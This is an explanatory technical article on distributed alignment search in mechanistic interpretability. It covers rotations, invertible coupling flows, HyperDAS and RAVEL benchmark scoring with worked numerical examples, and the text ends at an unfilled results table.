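# Invertible flows, hypernetworks and other non-linear maps in distributed alignment search

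## How distributed alignment search works and why it uses a rotation

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. It is a method from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out from a network's weights and activations how it turns inputs into outputs. The researcher starts with a guess about the algorithm. DAS then searches the network for counterparts to the algorithm's intermediate results by rotating the activations into new coordinates and swapping some of those coordinates between two inputs. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), and researchers still use it on language models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies it to pronoun choice, and *Arithmetic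 in the Wild* (2026) applies it to addition in Meta's open Llama models.

The rotation is a design choice, and later work replaces it with an invertible neural network or with a subspace selected by a second network for each prompt. These maps can find things that a rotation misses, but they make a good score harder to interpret.

### An algorithm, a swap and a score

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c. It might compute S = a + b first and then S + c. We can express this hypothesis about the network's steps as a high-level algorithm, a graph of variables with a, b and c as inputs, S as an inner variable and the total as output. Another hypothesis is that the network adds b and c first. Both algorithms always give the right total, so we can't tell them apart from inputs and outputs alone.

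The two algorithms can give different outputs when someone intervenes on their inner variables. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a base input (1, 2, 3), whose total is 6, and a source input (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9. If the first algorithm runs on the base with S set to its source value, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. This pair doesn't distinguish the two algorithms, because the rival's inner variable, b + c, is 11 in the source, and 1 + 11 is also 12. If the source is (4, 5, 7) instead, the first algorithm outputs 12 and the second outputs 13, so the test needs many pairs.

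An interchange intervention does the same thing to the network. The researcher runs the network on the source input and records the hidden state, which is the vector of activations at one layer (and, in a language model, one token position). They then run the base input, overwrite part of its hidden state with the recorded values, and let the network finish. For the original pair, the hypothesis predicts an output of 12 if the overwritten part holds S and nothing else important. An output of 6 means the swap did nothing, and an output of 15 means it carried over the whole source input.

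Such a swap tests more than a probe does. A probe is a small model trained to predict a variable from the hidden state, and it can succeed by using information that the network never uses. The 2021 paper describes a simple network built to show this. An interchange intervention succeeds only if the output changes in the right way.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts. An IIA is only meaningful relative to chance. If a network answers only yes or no, and the two answers are equally common, swapping irrelevant activations agrees with the algorithm about half the time, so an IIA of 55% is barely above chance. The sum of three numbers from 1 to 10 has 28 possible values, so chance is much lower and an IIA of 55% would be a strong result.

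The score is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops as a common foundation for interpretability methods. An algorithm abstracts a network when every change to one of the algorithm's variables has a counterpart in the network, and the two changes always lead to corresponding results. The algorithm may have only three variables while the network has thousands of activations, just as a description of weather fronts leaves out the molecules. IIA is a graded version of this all-or-nothing relation.

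### Finding the variable by rotation

Early work on causal abstraction looked for each variable in its own set of neurons, testing candidate sets one at a time. This method fails when a variable is spread over neurons that also carry other information.

The smallest case has two neurons. Suppose the rest of the network uses their sum for one purpose and their difference for another. The base hidden state is (3, 1) and the source hidden state is (0, 2). We want to give the base the source's sum, which is 2, and keep the base's difference, which is also 2. Swapping the first neuron gives (0, 1), with a sum of 1 and a difference of −1, so both quantities are wrong. Swapping the second instead gives (3, 2), with a sum of 5 and a difference of 1, which are also both wrong.

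If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the first new coordinate is the sum of the two activations divided by √2, and the other is the second activation minus the first, also divided by √2.

| | Neurons | Sum coordinate | Difference coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (3, 1) | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| Source | (0, 2) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Base after the swap | (2, 0) | 1.41 | −1.41 |

After we replace the base's sum coordinate with the source's, rotating back to the original axes gives (2, 0). This vector has the source's sum, 2, and keeps the base's difference, also 2. The variable was already present before the rotation, along a diagonal of the original axes.

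In a real network nobody knows the right angle, and there are hundreds or thousands of dimensions to turn. DAS learns the rotation:

1. Pick a layer, and in a language model a token position.
2. Fix the intervention size, which is the number of new coordinates assigned to each variable of the algorithm.
3. Run the base and source inputs, and multiply both hidden states by an orthogonal matrix, one that preserves all lengths and angles.
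4. Replace the assigned coordinates of the base with those of the source.
5. Multiply by the inverse matrix to return to the neurons' own coordinates, and run the rest of the network.
6. Compare the output with the one the algorithm gives under the same swap, adjust the matrix to bring the two closer, and repeat over many pairs.

For one variable and one source, steps 3 to 5 amount to

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(m \odot R\,h_s + (1-m) \odot R\,h_b\big)$$

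Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source hidden states, $R$ is the orthogonal matrix, and $m$ is a list of ones and zeros with a one at each assigned coordinate. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. With several variables, each has its own block of coordinates and can take its value from its own source. Step 6 minimises the cross-entropy

$$L(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p\big(y^{*}_{b,s} \mid b,\ h_b \leftarrow h'\big)$$

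where $y^{*}_{b,s}$ is the algorithm's output after the swap, 12 in the example above. The loss is small when the network gives that output a high probability. Gradient descent changes only $R$. The network's weights stay frozen, as does the algorithm, so any success has to come from how the map divides up the hidden state. But the target comes from the hypothesis, and the search rewards any $R$ that makes the hypothesis look true.

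Strictly, an orthogonal matrix may include a reflection as well as a rotation. This makes no difference, because flipping the sign of a coordinate does not affect a swap.

A little algebra shows how limited the operation is. Let $Q$ be the matrix whose columns are the $k$ directions assigned to the variable. Then the formula becomes

$$h' = h_b + Q\,Q^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

DAS subtracts the base hidden state from the source hidden state, keeps the part of the difference that lies in a $k$-dimensional linear subspace, and adds that part to the base. The subspace is the same for every input. The rotation affects the result only through this subspace, so *Arithmetic in the Wild* trains just the $k$ directions instead of a full square matrix. Finding the right site often takes the most computation because, as *PLOT* (2026) points out, it can require a separate fit at many candidate sites.

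### What the rotation finds in practice

The first test of DAS used a small network with three layers of 16 neurons. Given two pairs of objects, the network had to output true if both pairs contained equal objects or both contained unequal objects, and false otherwise. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for the equality of each pair. In the first layer, Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 1.00 with an intervention size of 8, and 0.88 with a size of 1. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. Chance is 0.50, so alignments in the neurons' own coordinates missed most of the structure. These results are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs.

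In the third layer, the same procedure scored 0.50. This may be because the network has already merged the two equalities into its answer, or because it still represents them in a form that no rotation can separate.

A perfect score can also mislead about what the network stores. In a second experiment, the same researchers studied BERT, an early language model, on sentence pairs that differ in one word. A variable for whether the first word entails the second (as "dog" entails "mammal") reached an IIA of 1.00. A second rotation within the subspace found by the first then split the variable's representation almost perfectly into parts that encode the identities of the two words. The network had therefore stored the words there but had not yet computed the relation between them.

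Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tested the three-number sum on a real model in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and ran DAS at each layer. Up to layer 4 they could locate the three inputs separately. At layer 11 only the total remained. In between, the hypothesis "first plus second" did better than the other two pairings, probably because the model reads from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second. But no pairing was fully accurate, which suggests that there is no single point at which the model cleanly represents S. The hypothesis that a single inner variable holds the full sum scored perfectly at every layer, but a perfect score is easy to get with a hypothesis that specifies almost nothing about the steps.

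Researchers usually choose the intervention size by trying several values. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size together with the rotation. It gives each variable a soft boundary that sharpens into a hard cut during training.

Their experiment also shows how to find the chance level when the answers are not evenly balanced. They asked Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, whether a price lay between two bounds, and tested four algorithms. As a baseline, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one. For the algorithm that checks each bound separately, this lowered IIA at one well-aligned location from 0.83 to 0.53. For two other algorithms, the baseline was about 0.60 because of how often the swap changes the correct answer, so their best learned scores, 0.70 and 0.72, were only about 0.1 above it.

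### What the rotation assumes

A rotation can isolate a variable only if the variable occupies a flat subspace. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks do encode variables this way. In a simple version, given in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), the hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. If the vectors for S lie in one subspace and everything else lies at right angles to it, the DAS swap replaces the base's term for S with the source's and changes nothing else. The right angles are an extra assumption, which some researchers drop by using any invertible linear map, which can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it.

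Linear encoding is reasonable to expect because networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can easily read information off a straight direction. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature has its own direction, is almost certainly false for transformer language models. Many features are approximately linear over a useful range, while others share directions or lie along curved surfaces. The hypothesis is also less precise than its name suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a given model, location, definition of the feature and dataset, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses.

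A rotation can still produce false positives. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with one extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject and connects to nothing. For example, this neuron might be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", while a second direction makes the verb singular below zero and plural above it. If the base is (−1, −0.5) and the source is (1, −0.5), both verbs are singular, but swapping along the 45-degree diagonal changes the base to (0, 0.5) and makes its verb plural. Gender then seems to control the verb, although the gender neuron has no influence on it. A rotation can transfer at most half of the difference in the gender neuron to the verb direction, whereas a general linear map can amplify that difference. This fits their theorems, which need stricter conditions for rotations than for invertible linear maps.

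The theory of causal abstraction requires the map to be a bijection, meaning that it can be undone exactly, but does not require it to be linear. The swap needs a bijection because the altered coordinates must map back to a single hidden state, and because swapping an input with itself should change nothing. Geiger and colleagues define the swap for any bijection and give the rotation as one natural example. The original DAS paper notes that a non-linear map would also work if it were invertible and differentiable, though it would be harder to implement efficiently. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the bijection an alignment map, whatever its form.

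A two-neuron example shows what a non-linear map could add. Suppose the variable is the hidden state's distance from the origin, and the angle carries something else. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (3, 0), the right result is (0, 3), which has the source's distance and the base's angle. No rotation followed by a swap produces that point, but swapping the distance in polar coordinates does. The map to polar coordinates is invertible everywhere except at the origin. Wu and colleagues conceded that their own method might miss variables that a network stores in a highly non-linear way.

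The same freedom weakens the test. The training objective rewards any map that makes the network's outputs match the algorithm's, and restricting the map to rotations limits how much of that match it can produce by itself. Sutter and colleagues proved, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that if the map can be any bijection, then any algorithm can be fitted to any network that solves the task. It is still unclear how flexible the map can be before a high IIA stops being evidence about the network.

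## How invertible neural networks replace the rotation

An alignment map that can bend as well as turn needs something other than a matrix. We can replace $R$ in the DAS formula with a neural network $\varphi$ that has an exact inverse, and leave the swap as it was:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(m \odot \varphi(h_s) + (1-m) \odot \varphi(h_b)\big)$$

Training barely changes either, except that gradient descent adjusts the weights of $\varphi$ instead of $R$. The difficulty is building a network that can follow curved structure and still be inverted exactly. The usual building blocks come from normalizing flows, stacks of invertible layers first developed to model probability distributions.

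### Why the map must be invertible

As with the rotation, the edited coordinates must map back to a single hidden state, and swapping an input with itself must change nothing. An ordinary neural network can't guarantee this because it can map two different hidden states to the same output, and no second network can then recover both.

An autoencoder comes closer, because we train its encoder $E$ and decoder $D$ together so that $D(E(h))$ is approximately $h$. But the remaining small difference, the reconstruction error, changes the state that the rest of the network receives. Suppose an autoencoder returns the state (3, 1) as (2.9, 1.2), and the rest of the network outputs "true" when the first activation exceeds the second by more than 1.8. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.7, so the output flips to "false" although we swapped nothing.

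Such errors can lower the IIA by damaging states that a good swap would have left intact. They can also raise it, because the training loss rewards the decoder for any change that pushes the output towards the algorithm's answer, including changes unrelated to the source input.

A partial repair is to add the base's reconstruction error back. If $z'$ is the code after the swap, we use

$$h' = h_b + D(z') - D(E(h_b))$$

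Swapping an input with itself is now harmless. But encoding the edited state $h'$ again may not give the edited coordinates $z'$, so we no longer know that $h'$ holds the source's value, even when we measure it with the encoder. With a bijection, $\varphi(h')$ always equals $z'$.

Training a separate network to act as the inverse is also hard. *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow* (2025) does this for image generation. It first trains an invertible network, then trains a second, unconstrained network to approximate the inverse of the first. A loss on the final reconstruction alone gave the second network too little guidance, so the method also matches its intermediate layers to those of the first. A slightly wrong inverse is less of a problem for image generation than for an interchange intervention.

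### Additive coupling layers

Many modern networks use residual blocks, which compute $y = x + F(x)$. To recover $x$ from $y$, we would have to subtract $F(x)$, but we need $x$ to compute $F(x)$. Some residual blocks have no inverse. For example, if $F(x) = -x$, the block maps every input to zero.

A coupling layer avoids this by splitting the vector into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and changing one half by an amount computed from the other. The half that did not change is still there afterwards, so we can recompute the amount and subtract it. Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, put two such steps in each block:

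$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1)$$

To invert the block, we take the steps in reverse order:

$$x_2 = y_2 - G(y_1), \qquad x_1 = y_1 - F(x_2)$$

$F$ and $G$ can be any neural networks, because inverting the block only requires running them forwards. For example, let both functions square their input, which has no inverse because 2 and −2 both give 4. If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the block outputs $y_1 = 1 + 4 = 5$ and $y_2 = 2 + 25 = 27$. The inverse then recovers $x_2 = 27 - 25 = 2$ and $x_1 = 5 - 4 = 1$.

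One block can also reproduce the earlier example in which a 45-degree rotation separated the sum of two neurons from their difference. If $F(x_2) = x_2$ and $G(y_1) = -y_1/2$, the new coordinates are $x_1 + x_2$ and $(x_2 - x_1)/2$. The base (3, 1) becomes (4, −1) and the source (0, 2) becomes (2, 1). Giving the base the source's first coordinate yields (2, −1), and the inverse turns this into (2, 0), just as the rotation did. The new coordinates are scaled differently from the rotated ones, but rescaling a coordinate in both runs doesn't affect the result of a swap.

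A stack of these blocks is a RevNet. Gomez and colleagues designed it to save memory. Training normally stores the activations of every layer, but a RevNet can recompute them from the layer above. Requiring invertibility barely reduced accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, their RevNet had an error rate of 23.10%, compared with 23.01% for a comparable ordinary network.

The inverse is exact only if the arithmetic has no rounding error. Gomez and colleagues found noticeable rounding errors with 32-bit numbers, but these did not significantly affect their final accuracy. The effect is easy to measure for an alignment map by passing hidden states through $\varphi$ and $\varphi^{-1}$ without a swap and checking whether the outputs change.

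Additive coupling also preserves volume, though it can bend a region into a new shape. Each step shifts one half of the vector by an amount that depends on the other half, like pushing a stack of cards sideways. The step's matrix of derivatives is triangular with ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is 1.

### A variable stored along a curve

Suppose a network with two neurons stores a variable as $h_2 - h_1^2$ and uses $h_1$ for something else. The base hidden state is (1, 3), so the variable's value is 3 − 1² = 2. The source hidden state is (2, 4.5), so the variable's value there is 4.5 − 2² = 0.5. We want to change the variable's value in the base to 0.5 without changing $h_1$.

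One additive block is enough, with $F = 0$ and $G(y_1) = -y_1^2$. The new coordinates are

$$y_1 = h_1, \qquad y_2 = h_2 - h_1^2$$

The base becomes (1, 2) and the source becomes (2, 0.5). Replacing the base's second coordinate with the source's gives (1, 0.5). To map this back to the original space, we add $y_1^2 = 1$ to the second entry and get (1, 1.5). Its second entry minus the square of its first is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which matches the source.

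| What we swap | Edited state | Value it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Second coordinate after the coupling layer | (1, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| $h_2$ directly | (1, 4.5) | 3.5 |
| $h_1$ directly | (2, 3) | −1 |
| The 45-degree diagonal | (2.25, 4.25) | −0.81 |

No other rotation angle solves the problem. After a rotation, call the assigned coordinate $u$ and the remaining one $v$. The edited state takes $u$ from the source and $v$ from the base. For it to hold the source's value with any base, the variable can't depend on $v$, so it must be constant along every line on which $u$ is fixed. But the states that share a value of $h_2 - h_1^2$ form a parabola, which contains no straight line. The same argument rules out every invertible linear map. Assigning both coordinates transfers the value, but only by copying the whole source state.

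A rotation can succeed by chance on a single pair. If we swap along a direction tilted about 16 degrees below the $h_1$ axis, the edited state is roughly (1.53, 2.85), which holds about 0.5. But the same direction fails on the base (3, 11), which also holds 2. The edited state then holds about −3.5, whereas the coupling layer gives (3, 9.5), which holds the correct value of 0.5.

In practice, $G$ is a small neural network that has to learn the curve $-y_1^2$ from the swaps. It only has to be accurate over the range of values that $h_1$ takes in the data.

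### Affine coupling and the likelihood term

The additive layer can shift a coordinate but not stretch it. RealNVP, a later flow, adds a scale factor. In the notation of Gomez and colleagues, with two networks $F$ and $G$, its affine coupling layer is

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 \odot \exp(F(x_1)) + G(x_1)$$

The inverse subtracts $G(y_1)$ and divides by $\exp(F(y_1))$, which is never zero. This layer can change volume, and it can handle in one step a variable such as $h_2/(1 + h_1^2)$, where one neuron sets the scale for the other. This variable is 2 for the base (1, 4) and 1 for the source (2, 5), and swapping the source's value into the base gives (1, 2).

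The scale factor was important for the original purpose of flows, which is density estimation. Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, describe the standard set-up. A flow $f$ sends data to a simple distribution, usually a normal one, and the probability density of a data point is

$$p(x) = p_z(f(x))\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

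Training adjusts the flow to make the observed data as probable as possible. This requires an inverse and a determinant that are both quick to compute, and enough flexibility to fit complicated data. DAS also needs the inverse and the flexibility, but its loss compares only outputs, so we can drop the likelihood term and don't need the determinant.

Researchers in other fields use flows in the same way. *Learning Approximate Isometric Embeddings for Efficient Template Placement* (2026) trains a flow purely as a change of coordinates for the parameters of a family of waveforms. *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (2026) notes that invertible neural networks share the architecture of flows but typically train on a mixture of supervised and unsupervised losses. It also notes that requiring them to be invertible can limit what they express.

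Preserving volume is a smaller handicap for an alignment map than for a density model. The variable $h_2/(1 + h_1^2)$ shows why. The map

$$y_1 = h_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}h_1^3, \qquad y_2 = \frac{h_2}{1 + h_1^2}$$

has a determinant of exactly 1, because the first coordinate expands by the same factor as the second one shrinks. Swapping $y_2$ has the same effect as before, since the new $y_1$ is only a relabelling of $h_1$. A density model has no such freedom. Draxler and colleagues proved that volume-preserving flows cannot fit every distribution. If such a flow is smooth and starts from a normal distribution, its density has a single peak, however many peaks the data have.

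There is one reason to bring the likelihood back. A swap can produce a hidden state that the network would never reach on a real input, and its behaviour there may tell us little about how it normally works. We could discourage this by adding a penalty for improbable edited states:

$$L = L_{\text{swap}} - \lambda \sum_{(b,s)} \log p(h')$$

Ideally, the flow turns natural hidden states into independent, normally distributed coordinates. If we draw the base and source independently, a mixture of their coordinates has the same distribution as either one, so the edited states are as natural as real ones. This ideal may conflict with the aim of DAS. If a variable is strongly correlated with other information in the hidden state, coordinates that isolate it can't be independent of the rest, and swapping it will create unusual combinations.

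*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) uses a penalty that doesn't require a density. The method aligns the hidden states of two networks so that information can pass between them. The penalty is for cases where we can record one network's activity but can't intervene on it, as with a brain. For each swap, Grant looks up a recorded hidden state that already has the desired values of the variables. The loss trains the edited state to be close to the recorded one in distance and direction.

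### How researchers have built non-linear maps

Frameworks for DAS often allow more kinds of maps than researchers test. Grant defines the alignment function as any learnable invertible function but restricts the experiments to orthogonal matrices multiplied by a scale factor. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) has a similarly general definition but covers only linear maps.

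Sutter and colleagues used RevNets. In the task of comparing two pairs of objects, the hidden state has 16 dimensions, and their main RevNet had 10 layers and a hidden size of 16. They trained it on 1,280,000 interventions. For the algorithm that computes both equalities, a third of these swapped the first equality, a third swapped the second, and a third swapped both. Training ran for at most 50 passes through the data and stopped after five passes without sufficient improvement.

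They also applied RevNets to Pythia, a family of open language models, on a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something. The RevNets had a hidden size of 64 and up to eight layers, and half of the hidden state's dimensions were assigned to the single variable. The maps trained on two passes through a million interventions. For the two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, training converged only after the researchers switched to 64-bit numbers and a higher learning rate. With one untrained model, the loss stayed flat between about steps 4,000 and 6,000 before suddenly dropping. Anyone who had stopped training on that plateau would have concluded that the algorithm did not fit. A low IIA from a non-linear map may therefore mean only that the map trained badly.

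Hirlimann, Liu and colleagues took a different approach in a 2025 competition on locating variables in language models. Entrants had to supply a trained map, a trained inverse and a list of the coordinates that hold the variable. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe the team's two methods, which both extend DAS. The first passes the features through a small network at the stage where DAS mixes base and source:

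$$\hat{x} = \tanh\big(W_d\,\text{GeLU}(W_u x)\big)$$

$W_u$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices. GeLU is a common smooth activation function, and tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The method applies this network only during training. The second method, which the organisers call an orthogonal non-linear projection, drops the matrices and keeps only the tanh.

Neither method uses a coupling network. The small network in the first has no exact inverse in general. The tanh in the second can be inverted in principle, but it acts on each coordinate separately, so applying it, swapping some coordinates and then inverting it exactly gives the same result as swapping them directly. If the tanh makes a difference, either the method does not fully invert it or the tanh changes which rotation the training finds. Arad and colleagues warn that expressive maps may find features that the model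 does not contain, and call for further validation.

### What determines a map's power

A RevNet's capacity depends on the number of layers, the width of the networks inside them, and the intervention size. Wider networks let each layer fit more complicated curves. With a larger intervention size, the swap copies more of the source's state, and at full size it copies all of it. Sutter and colleagues found that IIA generally rose with both width and intervention size.

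Depth matters because a layer can change one half of the vector using only the other half. Suppose the first half contains $c$ and the second half contains $a$ and $b$, and the variable is $b - a^2$. Both ingredients are in the same half, so no single step can combine them. Four steps can:

1. Add $c$ to $b$, which gives $b + c$.
2. Add $a^2$ to $c$, which gives $c + a^2$.
3. Subtract the new first half from the second entry, which gives $b - a^2$.
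4. Subtract $a^2$ from the first half, which restores $c$.

Flows often shorten this kind of detour by rotating or reordering the coordinates between layers, so that each layer splits them differently. Draxler and colleagues treat a rotation followed by a coupling layer as the basic unit. A map built from these units includes the ordinary DAS rotation as a special case, because its coupling layers can learn the identity function.

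The number of parameters doesn't reliably show how flexible a map is. An orthogonal matrix for a hidden state with 1,024 dimensions has 523,776 free parameters. An additive block for the same hidden state, whose two inner networks each have one hidden layer of 64 units, has only about 131,000 weights, but it can represent non-linear maps, which a rotation cannot.

With enough layers, coupling flows can approximate almost any smooth invertible map. Teshima, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Coupling-based Invertible Neural Networks Are Universal Diffeomorphism Approximators*, proved this for flows that combine affine coupling layers with invertible linear maps. For any target map, bounded region and tolerance, there is a flow of this type whose average error over the region is below the tolerance. The proof breaks the target into a sequence of simpler maps that each change only one coordinate,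 and approximates each one. Ishikawa, Teshima and colleagues (2022), in *Universal approximation property of invertible neural networks*, extended the approach to networks defined by differential equations. *Universality of parametric Coupling Flows over parametric diffeomorphisms* (2022) proves that coupling flows that take extra parameters as input can approximate a map's derivatives as well as its values.

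A flow that only approximates its target is still exactly invertible, so even a rough approximation avoids the reconstruction error of an autoencoder.

The theorem has limits that affect its use in DAS. It covers affine coupling, so it does not apply directly to RevNets, which use only additive coupling. It also concerns smooth invertible maps, which can't tear or glue space. In the earlier example, a variable is stored as the distance from the origin. States at the same distance form a circle, while states that share a coordinate after a flow on the plane form an endless curve, and no continuous invertible map turns one into the other. A flow can approximate polar coordinates only after we cut a wedge out of the plane.

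A flow that exists in theory may also be hard to train. Draxler and colleagues point out that earlier universality proofs, including the one by Teshima and colleagues, rely on ill-conditioned networks, in which a tiny change in the input can cause a huge change in the output.

Sutter and colleagues ran into such a practical limit when they tested an algorithm whose inner variable is a copy of the first object in the equality task. Their RevNet exceeded an IIA of 0.99 on its training data when trained on 1,000 interventions, but did not exceed 0.55 when trained on 1,280,000, where chance is about 0.50. They concluded that it probably lacked the capacity to fit the larger set. The information seemed to be present, since no two of the inputs they sampled had the same hidden state. But in the third layer, the closest states that agreed on both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, compared with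 0.015 for states that disagreed on at least one. To swap the identity of the first object, the RevNet would have to separate states that were very close together.

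## Hypernetworks and non-linear maps on language-model benchmarks

In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out to avoid the search over token positions that DAS needs in a language model. Their method keeps the linear swap of DAS but makes it more flexible by using a hypernetwork, a network whose output sets the parameters of another function, to pick a subspace for each prompt. They tested it on RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether a method can change one fact about an entity without changing the others.

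### What RAVEL measures

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. Each type of entity has four to six attributes. For a city, these are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The tests generally use only prompts that the model answers correctly.

Suppose we think a subspace holds a city's continent. The base input is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source input is "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping the subspace should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". If the base input is "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as "French". RAVEL scores these two requirements separately:

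- The cause score is the share of swaps that give the base the source's value, when the prompt asks about the target attribute.
- The iso score is the share of swaps that leave the answer unchanged, when the prompt asks about another attribute.
- The disentangle score is the average of the two.

A method that does nothing gets a cause score near 0 and an iso score of 100, so its disentangle score is about 50. The baseline for comparison is therefore 50, not 0. Some methods score lower, such as swapping the entire hidden state at the entity's last token, which scored about 40 on Llama 2 7B because it also changed the other attributes.

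Plain DAS trains only for cause, and its subspaces tend to carry extra information. The one it found for continent also changed the time zone in 62% of swaps. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS (MDAS), which adds a loss for each attribute that should stay the same:

$$L = L_{\text{cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A^{*} \neq A} L_{\text{iso}}(A^{*})$$

Here $A$ is the target attribute and $n$ is the number of attributes. Both losses are cross-entropies, as in DAS, and differ only in which answer counts as correct. The extra loss raised the disentangle score from 57.3 to 65.6 on prompts with new wording and from 56.5 to 60.1 on new entities.

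Intervening on a larger subspace usually transfers the target attribute more reliably but disturbs more of the others, so one score improves while the other worsens. MDAS did well with about 4% of the dimensions, but it could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. All five supervised methods in the study had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the model stores them together. If a more flexible method appeared to separate them, the disentangle score would rise whether the result was an improvement or a false positive.

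### How HyperDAS chooses tokens and a subspace

MDAS needs a separate subspace for every attribute and a token position chosen by hand, usually the last token of the entity. HyperDAS chooses both from a description of the concept. Suppose the description is "the country of a city", the base input is "Vienna is in" and the source input is "I love Paris". The model should answer "France" after the swap. HyperDAS proceeds as follows:

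1. A transformer with eight blocks processes the description. In each block, two extra attention modules bring in the target model's hidden states from the base run and the source run. They have access to every layer of the target model. The result is a vector $e$ that combines the concept with information about both prompts.
2. For each pair of a base token and a source token, HyperDAS combines their hidden states at the chosen layer and compares the combination with $e$. This gives a matrix of scores, with an extra column for leaving a base token alone. A softmax turns the scores into weights $G$ between 0 and 1. In the example, the large weight pairs "nna", the last piece of "Vienna", with "Paris".
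3. HyperDAS uses these weights to mix the hidden states into a replacement $\tilde h_b$ for each base token $b$:

$$\tilde h_b = G_{b,\text{keep}}\,h_b + \sum_c G_{b,c}\,h_{s,c}$$

4. A small feed-forward network, or MLP, turns $e$ into a vector $v$, which determines the subspace.
5. HyperDAS swaps that subspace between $h_b$ and $\tilde h_b$, and the target model finishes its run.

Step 4 needs a way to produce a different orthogonal basis for each prompt. HyperDAS starts from a matrix $Q_0$ that is the same for all prompts, and reflects its columns:

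$$H_v = I - 2\,\frac{v v^{\top}}{v^{\top} v}, \qquad Q_v = H_v Q_0$$

$H_v$ is a Householder reflection, which mirrors every vector in the plane at right angles to $v$. Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so the columns of $Q_v$ are still orthogonal. The swap then has the same form as in DAS:

$$h'_b = h_b + Q_v Q_v^{\top}(\tilde h_b - h_b)$$

In an example with two neurons, $Q_0$ is the direction (1, 0), the base state is (3, 1) and the source state is (0, 2). If $v$ is (1, −1), the reflection turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the swap replaces the second neuron's value and gives (3, 2). If $v$ is (1, −2), the reflection turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8), and the swap gives (2.4, 0.2).

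Each intervention is linear in the base and source states once $v$ and the token weights are fixed. But a transformer computes $v$ from both prompts, so the choice of subspace can depend on the prompts in a highly non-linear way.

### What a subspace for each prompt can do

The swap still limits where the edited state can go. If one source token replaces one base token, some algebra gives

$$h' - \tfrac{1}{2}(h_b + h_s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(2Q_vQ_v^{\top} - I)(h_s - h_b)$$

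The matrix in brackets is a reflection, so it preserves length. The edited state therefore always lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the base state to the source state, a limit that a RevNet does not have.

Suppose again that a variable is stored as the distance from the origin, and the angle is used for something else. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (3, 0), the correct result is (0, 3). No choice of subspace reaches this point, because it is about 2.9 from the midpoint of the two states and the sphere of reachable points has a radius of only about 1.6. Swapping along the direction (3, 1) gives (2.4, 1.8), which has the right distance of 3 but changes the angle from 90 degrees to about 37. On RAVEL, such a swap would succeed on cause but could fail on iso.

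Sun and colleagues state that HyperDAS will succeed only if the concept has linear features. The example suggests qualifying this claim, because a subspace chosen for each pair can pass half of the test even when the variable isn't linear.

DAS uses one alignment map to assign coordinates to every hidden state, but HyperDAS can assign different coordinates to the same base state when the source changes. It therefore doesn't provide the single map that causal abstraction requires. A high score supports only the weaker claim that, for each pair of prompts, some subspace transfers the attribute.

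The subspaces may not vary much in practice. Sun and colleagues compared the vectors $v$ from many city prompts and found that they were all fairly similar, and that those for the same attribute clustered more tightly. The vectors for latitude and longitude were nearly the same. This matches the earlier difficulty in separating those two attributes and is some evidence that HyperDAS responds to how the model stores them.

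### Results on Llama 3

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They used 128 of the 4,096 dimensions and reported each method's best layer between 10 and 15. They trained an asymmetric variant, which can use different rules to choose tokens in the base and the source, and a symmetric variant, which treats the two inputs alike. Each cell below gives the cause score, then the iso score.

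| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS, asymmetric | HyperDAS, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
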